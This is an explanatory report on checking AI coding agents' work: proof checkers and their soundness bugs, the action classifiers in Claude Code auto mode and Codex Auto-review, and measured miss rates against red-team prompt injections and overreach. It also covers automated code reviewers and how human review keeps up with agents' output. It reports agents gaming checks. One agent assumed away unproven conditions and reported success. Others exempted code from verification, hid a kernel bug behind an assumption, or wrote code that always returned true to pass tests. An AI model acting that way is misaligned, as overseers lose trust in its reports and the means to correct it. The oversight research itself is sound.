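For the refund function, the unverified parts would include the database, the web server and the payment company's library. De Moura proposes verifying these layers too, starting with the ones that the most software depends on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the machine code that the processor runs, so a compiler bug can't invalidate their theorem. Philipp's proofs are about the source code, so they still depend on an ordinary compiler.

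### When the checker accepts a false proof

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold. It includes the proof checker, which Kleppmann described as "virtually impossible" to fool. In July 2026, a researcher published a false proof that Lean's core checker accepted. Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that an independently written checker accepted it too. Lean's developers had a fix ready the day after the bug report, but de Moura warned that "this is going to keep happening" because AI is good at exploiting such flaws.

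Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different flaw, which affected only proofs that also relied on Lean's compiler. The core checker worked correctly, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed the dependence on the compiler. The developers have fixed this flaw too.

An agent is unlikely to write a proof that exploits such a flaw by accident, but agents do look for easier ways to pass. Philipp's agent once told the verifier to assume the conditions that it couldn't prove, and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began marking code as exempt from verification. In the xv6 project, an agent stuck on a kernel bug added an assumption that hid the bug.

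These shortcuts are easier to catch than a flaw in the checker. Ye and colleagues copied only the agent's own code and proofs into a clean version of the project and rejected any unapproved assumptions. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to complete, 14% failed because the graders judged its attempt to be cheating. Philipp couldn't ban exemptions outright, because code that uses the network needs them, so a person still has to review each one.

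### Assumptions about machines, companies and people

A proof about software also relies on a description of the hardware. The xv6 project used the official model of its processor and found a bug in it. One processor core could accidentally restore an entry that another core had removed from a table that controls access to memory. The researchers checked their model of the machine against an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. These tests make a serious mismatch less likely, but they can't rule one out.

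The refund contract depends on assumptions about the payment company. If the customer has closed the card and the company rejects the payment, clause 2 still requires the shop to record a refund that the customer never received. The shop would have to add the company's possible replies to the contract and trust that the company behaves as documented.

The simple proof also assumes that nothing else changes *R* while the function is running. If $30 remains on an order and two support workers refund it at the same moment, both requests could pass the check before either updates the total. Verifiers can handle this kind of concurrency, and the xv6 proof covers several processor cores working at once. But someone has to include concurrency in the model, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were weak at setting up reasoning about it.

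No version of the contract covers a thief who has a support worker's password. The thief would pass the check in clause 7 because the account belongs to the support staff.

### Properties that are hard to state

Some requirements are precise but can't be expressed in a given tool. An encryption program that takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others can reveal the keys to anyone who measures its timing. De Moura points out that a proof can rule this out if the proof system supports reasoning about time. Philipp's verifier didn't, so Philipp used measuring tools instead and required the agent's code to pass their checks before accepting it. The theorems about xv6 don't yet show that one program can't learn another's data, or that xv6 will eventually respond.

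Philipp recommends turning every property that matters into an automatic check with a clear pass or fail, even if the check isn't a proof. That isn't always possible. The messaging program in Philipp's project also had to look acceptable and respond smoothly, and a person had to judge both. For the shop, a person might have to judge whether support staff can tell from the refund page which order they are about to refund.

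## Using other models to check the agent

A proof checker can verify only what someone has stated formally, but a language model can compare a command or a code change with a request written in plain English. Proponents of this approach would use such models to approve an agent's actions while it works and to review its pull requests afterward.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that agents write more code than people have time to read, so only a machine can read all of it. They report that by October 2025, OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. They also argue that checking code can take less computation than writing it. To write the refund function, an agent has to search through many possible designs, but a reviewer can show that the function is wrong by suspecting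 one bug and confirming it with a test. In their experiment, a reviewer that used a small fraction of the computation used by the code's author still found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. Reducing the reviewer's computation hurt its performance more when a model had written the code.

Unlike a human reviewer, a model also doesn't get tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In the company's experiment with 1,053 testers, people caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat.

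The last argument for a separate checker is that OpenAI trains its agent to finish the user's task, which gives the agent a reason to treat an approval as an obstacle. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) points out that a separate checker only has to decide whether an action should run.

### What an action classifier reads

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both use a model instead of a person to answer approval prompts. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and interactive sessions on every plan now normally start in it.

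In auto mode, Claude Code allows most file reads and most edits inside the project folder without running a classifier, since a developer can inspect and undo the edits with Git. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier unless one of the developer's own rules already covers them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

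Codex consults its reviewer less often, because the reviewer, itself a Codex agent, judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

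The two checkers receive different information, according to Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Auto-review*:

| Information | Auto mode's classifier | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's actions | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Results of those actions | No | Relevant ones |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

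Anthropic withholds the agent's words because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It withholds results because prompt injections arrive in them. Suppose a customer's complaint contains an instruction for the shop's agent to send the payment key to an unknown address. The classifier receives only the command to send the key, which the developer never asked for, and not the complaint. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions.

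If the developer asks the agent to delete a test order and it deletes order 4417, the classifier may be unable to tell whether 4417 is a test order, because that information was in the database's reply, which the classifier doesn't see. Codex's reviewer can use the reply and run read-only checks of its own, but any hostile text in the reply reaches it too. Anthropic has since reduced this problem slightly. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now checks the state of the repository and passes the result to the classifier. A separate program also scans incoming results for prompt injection and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

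### What the checkers refuse, and when a person takes over

By default, auto mode blocks the agent from deploying to production, force pushing (which overwrites a branch's history) and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It also blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved.

Developers can lift many of these blocks by specifically asking for the action. Telling the agent "you can force-push" has no effect unless the developer also names the branch. The permission normally covers one action. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a developer who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can specify other actions that the classifier must never approve. If the classifier fails to return a decision, Claude Code blocks the action.

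According to OpenAI, Auto-review can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorized it clearly enough. It is meant to block actions that leak private data, search for credentials, do lasting damage to security settings, or cause destruction that is hard to reverse. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer also judges the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

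Both products limit how long an agent can keep running into refusals. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the developer. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

### How many dangerous actions get through

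The miss rates in the table below range from under 1% to 81%. The highest comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of auto mode by researchers outside Anthropic. The companies reported the other figures themselves. OpenAI reports catch rates, or recall, of 90.3% on overreach and 99.3% on prompt injection, which the table converts into miss rates.

| Checker | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed |
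|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, early version | 52 real cases of overreach at Anthropic | 17% |
| Auto mode, early version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, early version | Out-of-scope actions on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Auto mode, before and after changes | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 12%, then 7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% |
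| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

The 17% figure is the only one in the table based on dangerous actions that agents attempted in ordinary work, but it rests on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also chose to accept more misses in order to reduce false alarms. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission for a force push.

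The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic studied some of the attacks and strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but also missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. These attacks are more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, and the company warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

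Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code tasks such as canceling jobs and cleaning up old files, with a clear goal but an unclear limit on what the agent could touch. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached auto mode's classifier, which doesn't check most edits inside the project folder. Of the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

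Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, show why these tasks are so hard. They ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on a third agent, Qwen Code. The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier commands. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that limit.

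The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and reran the same checkers on the recorded actions. Miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents themselves received the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Using stronger models as checkers did not consistently improve results on the original requests.

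Much of the 81% therefore measures how badly a checker infers unstated rules. The figure is still relevant because developers often leave rules unstated, as in the shop's one-line refund instruction. The added sentences also came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy developer's instructions may not be. Even with clear rules, Codex's checker approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, apparently because it rated the likely harm as low.

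### Why the miss rates can't be ranked

A checker's miss rate depends heavily on the mix of actions in the test. A checker that misses 5% of blatant data thefts and 70% of ambiguous deletions would miss 11.5% overall on a test with nine thefts for every deletion. With nine deletions for every theft, it would miss 63.5%.

The tests also define "dangerous" differently. Anthropic's 52 cases are actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterward, while Ji and colleagues counted anything outside their answer key. Some figures cover the whole permission system and others only the actions that reach the model. The agents and checkers changed between tests too. So comparing Auto-review's 9.7% on synthetic overreach with auto mode's 17% on real cases, or with its 7%, doesn't show which is better.

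Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested both products on the same 72 prompt injections, trying each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models on average, so the classifier had very few attacks to stop. Auto-review made a bigger difference, lowering the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026), who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026, said he would love to believe the result of zero but wanted more independent confirmation.

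Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

Neither company presents its checker as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review isn't meant to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

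### How OpenAI's automated reviewer decides what to report

An automated reviewer checks the finished change. Earlier reviewers often received only the changed lines, perhaps with some surrounding code, but OpenAI's can search the whole repository and run code to test a suspicion. In the shop, it could compare the refund function with the other functions behind the staff page, find that the others all check who is calling, and then send a request as a customer to see whether the refund goes through. Trębacz and colleagues found that a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had repository access and could run code.

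The reviewer doesn't report everything it suspects. OpenAI wants the expected benefit of a comment to exceed its expected cost:

value = *p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the probability that the finding is correct, *S* is the cost saved by fixing the bug, *V* is the cost of having a person verify the finding, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm.

As an illustration, suppose the reviewer is 80% sure that a bug lets customers issue their own refunds. Cleaning up after the bug would take 600 minutes, and checking the reviewer's comment takes 15. A false alarm also does harm equivalent to another 30 minutes, through lost trust and distraction. The expected saving from reporting the bug is 0.8 × 600 − 15 − 0.2 × 30 = 459 minutes, so the reviewer should report it.

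With the same figures, the comment is worth making whenever *p* is above 45/630, or about 7%. If the bug would waste only 20 minutes, *p* has to be above 90%. So a reviewer should raise even a faint suspicion about payments, but not a doubtful point of style.

Verification can take much longer than 15 minutes. In a talk with the same title as the article, Trębacz recalled dismissing comments on her own code as wrong, then discovering after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. An hour of checking would double the threshold for the refund bug to about 14%. The formula also treats each comment separately, but a developer who has chased several false alarms may stop reading the comments. OpenAI therefore accepted that its reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Teams can change this balance in their instructions to the reviewer.

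In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud version wrote entirely. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Authors found many of the comments useful enough to act on, but these figures don't measure the share of bugs the reviewer caught. An author may follow a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one, and nobody knows how many bugs were in the 64% of pull requests that drew no comment.

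Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could treat a clean review as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz said in the talk that this had already begun. The reviewer and the agent that writes the code also use the same underlying model, so OpenAI watches for signs that the agent is learning to get around the reviewer.

### How many bugs automated reviewers find

Measuring a catch rate requires code with known bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built the benchmark CRBugBench from 1,000 pull requests in 98 open-source projects. In half of the pull requests, a human reviewer had caught a bug before the merge. In the other half, the bug was merged and fixed later. The agent had to review the original change without knowing that it contained a bug, and rank its findings by severity. Three other models then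 judged whether any of the top five findings described the bug.

The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs at an average cost of $2.97 per review. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Progress has been quick. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7%, and Opus 5 reached 71.9% in July.

The benchmark paper calculates that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure adds the half that people caught to 64.2% of the other half. It assumes that people would review just as carefully when an automated reviewer is also checking the code, which OpenAI's warning about over-reliance gives some reason to doubt. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six findings per pull request, and at most a few of them would have concerned the known bug. The rest may have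 been other real problems or false alarms.

Catch rates fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 pull requests from a large company's private code. One reason is that only 22.8% of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The refund function's missing check is similarly hard to catch, because the function's own lines look fine. Agents also did worse on large changes and on changes meant to fix other bugs. Human reviewers were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and agents were relatively better at spotting severe bugs.

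Review tools scored lower on other benchmarks from 2026. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the strongest systems detected about a third of the known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that tools including Claude Code and Codex identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. These results make it risky to assume that a given product catches seven bugs in ten. They don't contradict CRBugBench, because the tests used different bugs, models and tools, and an agent can write a useful review without repeating what a person said.

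### Teams that ship code nobody has read

Some teams already let agents write, check and merge most of their code, and call this a software factory. A "lights-off" factory has little or no human supervision. Yang and colleagues conclude from CRBugBench that people are still needed in review, because even the best agent missed more than 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had found.

The OpenAI team whose million-line codebase Monperrus cites comes close to a lights-off factory. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) explains that people may review the team's pull requests but don't have to, and agents now do almost all the reviewing. An agent can start its own copy of the application, reproduce a bug, record a video of it, write a fix and merge it. The team merges code with more faults than most teams would accept, because it can correct them quickly and wants to avoid delays. People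 still set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and judge the outcome. In *Human Judgment Doesn't Leave the Software Factory, It Relocates*, Osmani (2026) likewise wants a factory to keep a human owner.

Unread code deteriorated at first. Agents copied weak patterns already in the repository, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote their preferences down as rules and had other agents look for violations. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

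StrongDM, which makes software for managing access to company systems, banned human review. McCarthy (2026) describes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* how the company's agents at first cheated on narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". The team responded with scenarios, descriptions of what a user is trying to do from start to finish. The team often keeps the scenarios outside the codebase so that the agents can't tailor their code to them. A model judges each run, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

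StrongDM also had agents build working imitations of services such as Slack and Jira. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour on them and cause failures that would be dangerous on the real services. A shop could build a similar imitation of its payment company's service. One hidden scenario might drop the connection after each refund and check that the customer receives the money only once. This would expose the double refund without anyone having to read the function.

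This method has two weaknesses. Scenarios catch a fault only if somebody thinks of the situation in which it occurs, so a shop that never considered gift vouchers would probably have no scenario about them. A satisfaction score also doesn't show how serious the failures are. With a score of 99%, the one run in a hundred that failed could have shown a clumsy message or refunded the wrong person.

Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective. He was surprised to find security software built this way. He also questioned the cost, since McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on models. McCarthy's account shows that a team can work this way, but it doesn't include the number of bugs that reached customers, so readers can't judge from it how safe the software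 is.

At a smaller software factory, a growing share of the effort appears to go into guardrails such as tests. Cate (2026), in *Is the software factory working?*, reports on a team of two engineers that uses automated checks to decide what gets merged. Over six months, the team's pull requests increased 24-fold. The share for new features fell from 66% to 16%, while the share for guardrails rose from 12% to 36%. In absolute numbers, feature pull requests grew almost sixfold and guardrail pull requests 72-fold.

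## Whether human reviewers catch the errors and keep up with the volume

A team that merges an agent's code without reading it misses any errors its reviewers would have caught. How many errors reviewers catch depends on how carefully they check the code and how much of it there is.

### People and a classifier on the same dangerous commands

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its action classifier with people answering approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed,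 so approving it did no harm.

143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so checking every command with both would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change. Approval fatigue could explain the testers' drop, but people who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to present the dangerous command.

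The comparison probably favors the classifier. Anthropic sells it and ran the study, and a classifier ought to recognize clearly dangerous commands. The testers also had less reason to be careful than a developer who would have to answer for wiping the shop's order table, since approving a deletion in a throwaway environment did them no harm and let them finish sooner. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so some of the 143 may simply have been people who refuse more often.

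Developers at work therefore probably catch more than 13.6%. But they would have to catch more than six times that share to match the classifier, and their habits don't suggest that they do. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

### Harm in real sessions

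Anthropic's comparison, mentioned earlier, used real sessions instead of an artificial task. It covered only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database would score 7 for severity.

The rates of 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode include only unrequested harm that scored 7 or more. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

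Users chose their own mode, which weakens the comparison, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because the agent attempted something that the classifier then blocked, the auto mode percentage falls even if the number of harmful sessions stays the same. The comparison supports the experiment, but it can't show that auto mode halves the risk for a given developer.

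### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Most commands are routine and an attentive person would approve them too, so the low rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The higher rate for plans shows that users do refuse when they have an opinion about what the agent is asking.

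A plan gives reviewers more to judge than a single command does. It usually describes the result in ordinary language before the work starts. A developer who wanted refunds to go to the customer's card would probably notice a plan to build store credit, but could easily miss the same mistake in a command that edits a file. This suggests asking people about a few larger decisions and leaving most single commands to the sandbox and the classifier.

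But developers also reject sound plans because they have changed their minds or want to add a detail, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors. To find out whether people notice a dangerous step in a plan, Anthropic would have to repeat the experiment with altered plans instead of altered commands.

### Whether maintainers accept code that passes its tests

People may be much better at reviewing pull requests than at answering prompts, because reviewing is slower and more deliberate. In March 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a study of how maintainers judge agents' code. It gave 296 AI-written changes to four maintainers from three open-source projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The changes attempted to fix real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades each fix with automated tests. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed those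 tests.

To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling them whether a person or an agent had written each change. They accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided the agents' acceptance rates by that figure, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests.

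Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's standards. As the models improved, more of the failures were these milder ones. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, for example, the share of acceptable changes barely rose, but many more of the unacceptable ones passed the tests and failed only on quality.

These results partly support human review, because the maintainers objected to a lot of code that had passed automated tests. They also show that a reviewer's verdict is partly subjective. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, although they considered those changes, on average, about 90% of the way to being ready. If the shop sent its refund function to a single reviewer, the decision might depend on which reviewer it chose.

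The study measures how strict reviewers are, not how many bugs they find. METR didn't plant any faults, and a maintainer could have rejected a sound change or accepted a broken one. The conditions also differed from ordinary work in ways that pull in opposite directions:

- The agents had a single attempt, while the human authors had usually revised their changes after feedback.
- METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.
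- The maintainers couldn't run the automated checks they normally use.
- The changes were small. The human ones averaged about 17 lines.

### How current agents do

The agents in METR's study date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. A more recent benchmark, FrontierCode, also tests whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, by the coding company Cognition, more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build the first version, spending about 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks. A change passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would require before merging it.

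According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a list of requirements written by maintainers. The requirements cover whether the change works, breaks anything else, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions. Writing them in advance removes some of the disagreement that METR found, because every agent is graded against the same list.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the company's comparison. This score can't be compared with METR's figure to measure progress, because the tasks and grading differ. It also may not be the share of changes fit to merge, since the first FrontierCode reported a score separately from its pass rate. Still, the result suggests that on difficult problems,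 even the strongest public agents often write code that a maintainer would send back.

### Security flaws in changes that projects accepted

Reviewers who are strict about style can still miss security holes. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) examined 675 of agents' security-related pull requests. They ran Semgrep, which scans code for known vulnerability patterns, on each project before and after the change. The change introduced at least one new alert in 104 cases (15.4%).

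The most common alerts, at 36.2%, concerned search patterns that a carefully chosen input can make extremely slow. Another 13.0% concerned operating-system commands that an attacker might insert text into, and 10.3% concerned file paths that an attacker might redirect.

If reviewers were catching these problems, the changes they rejected should contain more of them. Rabbi and colleagues break down the results by agent, and adding up their figures gives this comparison:

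| Outcome | Pull requests | With at least one new alert |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14.4%) |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

Projects were about as likely to merge a change with an alert as one without. Rejections often had other causes, such as inactivity or missing tests. But the change with the most alerts (109) was not merged, so very large numbers of alerts may have made a difference.

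This is weak evidence that reviewers miss vulnerabilities, because scanners raise many false alarms and a reviewer who ignored an alert may have been right. Scanners can also miss flaws caused by an absent check, as in the shop's refund function, and these figures don't include the flaws they miss.

Reviewers seem to be more careful with security work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition of such work, which included security tests and documentation, and found 1,293 pull requests by agents that met it. Projects merged these less often than agents' other changes and took longer to decide on them. However, rejection had more to do with how complex and wordy a pull request was than with whether it mentioned a security topic. Reviewers may have sensibly rejected changes that were hard to read, without finding the flaws in them.

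Both studies drew on the same collection of 33,596 agent pull requests, most of them from the first seven months of 2025, so they aren't independent and the agents they cover are now old. Neither study can show what share of security flaws reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many real flaws the changes contained. CRBugBench can't show what share of bugs in general human reviewers catch either, because its designers built it so that reviewers had caught half of the bugs in it.

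### What happened when a company doubled its output

Even good reviewers can't catch errors in changes they don't have time to open. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's internal records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

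The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. Since early 2025, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

| | Before the target | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
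| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement. It partly replaced human review instead of only adding to it.

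People were also reviewing more code than before, which the percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests that the company used to produce, it now produced about 310. The number that reviewers commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The company had added a large amount of code that got little or no careful review.

Individual reviewers coped with the extra work mainly by approving more changes without comment. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so it seems unlikely that reviewers simply had less to say, although a silent approval may follow a careful reading, especially of a simple change.

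He and colleagues also compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target, the AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge and drew about 9% more human comments. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests the delay came more from a shortage of reviewers' time than from a need for extra repairs. The delay would probably have been longer if the company hadn't begun approving some changes automatically toward the end of the study.

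This was only one company, and it was unusually keen on AI tools. It put no limit on spending on them and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. A company with older software may have fewer changes to review, but it may also have fewer people who understand the code well enough to review them.

Installing an automated reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce the work left for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) followed GitHub projects that adopted Copilot's automated reviewer and estimated that maintainers' workload rose by about 14%. People submitted about 8% more pull requests afterward, and bots about 5% more. The pull requests from people became smaller, so each may have been easier to check. Quick automated feedback may have encouraged people to submit more often.

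Open-source projects can also accept fewer contributions from strangers. Rahman and colleagues describe a study of 294 repositories in which Afroz and colleagues estimate that the merge rate for people who contribute to a project only once was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Accepting fewer contributions protects reviewers' time, but some of the people turned away might have become regular contributors.

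### Whether agents' changes go unreviewed

A widely quotable figure from open-source projects is that 61% of agents' pull requests get no review. It comes from Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, who studied the same collection of 33,596 pull requests as Rabbi and Siddiq. But the figure says more about the projects than about the agents. In projects for which they also had changes written by people, the two kinds got about the same amount of human attention:

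| | Agents' changes, all projects | Agents' changes, projects with both | People's changes, the same projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Comments from agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Comments from at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Duma and colleagues also counted a pull request as unreviewed if nobody had commented on it, because they couldn't tell a silent approval from no review. At the company in He's study, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and Duma's method would count none of those as human review. The true share of agents' changes that nobody looks at is therefore probably well below 61%.

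How people took part did depend on who had written the code. Ordinary review comments made up 93.6% of human comments on code written by people, but 65.5% on code written by agents. Another 25.9% of the human comments on agent-written code were instructions to an agent, for example to fix a failing check. Some of those instructions must have followed a careful reading, but a project that counts them as reviews will overestimate how much scrutiny its code gets.

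Two other studies found that pull requests made by or with AI were reviewed less often, though the size of the gap varied. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) averaged the review rates of individual projects, so that the largest projects wouldn't dominate, and found that agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to get a review, but that the difference was shrinking. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source projects for AI research between early 2024 and mid-2026. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

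That gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. The review rate fell below 30% among the contributors they call fleet operators, whose work showed the most automation. A developer who occasionally uses an agent seems to get about as much review as anyone else. The changes most likely to go unreviewed come from people who submit far more than their colleagues can read.

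### Longer conversations and quicker decisions

When people do discuss an agent's code, the conversation tends to run slightly longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when an agent had written the code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so the increase is about one extra round in every five conversations.

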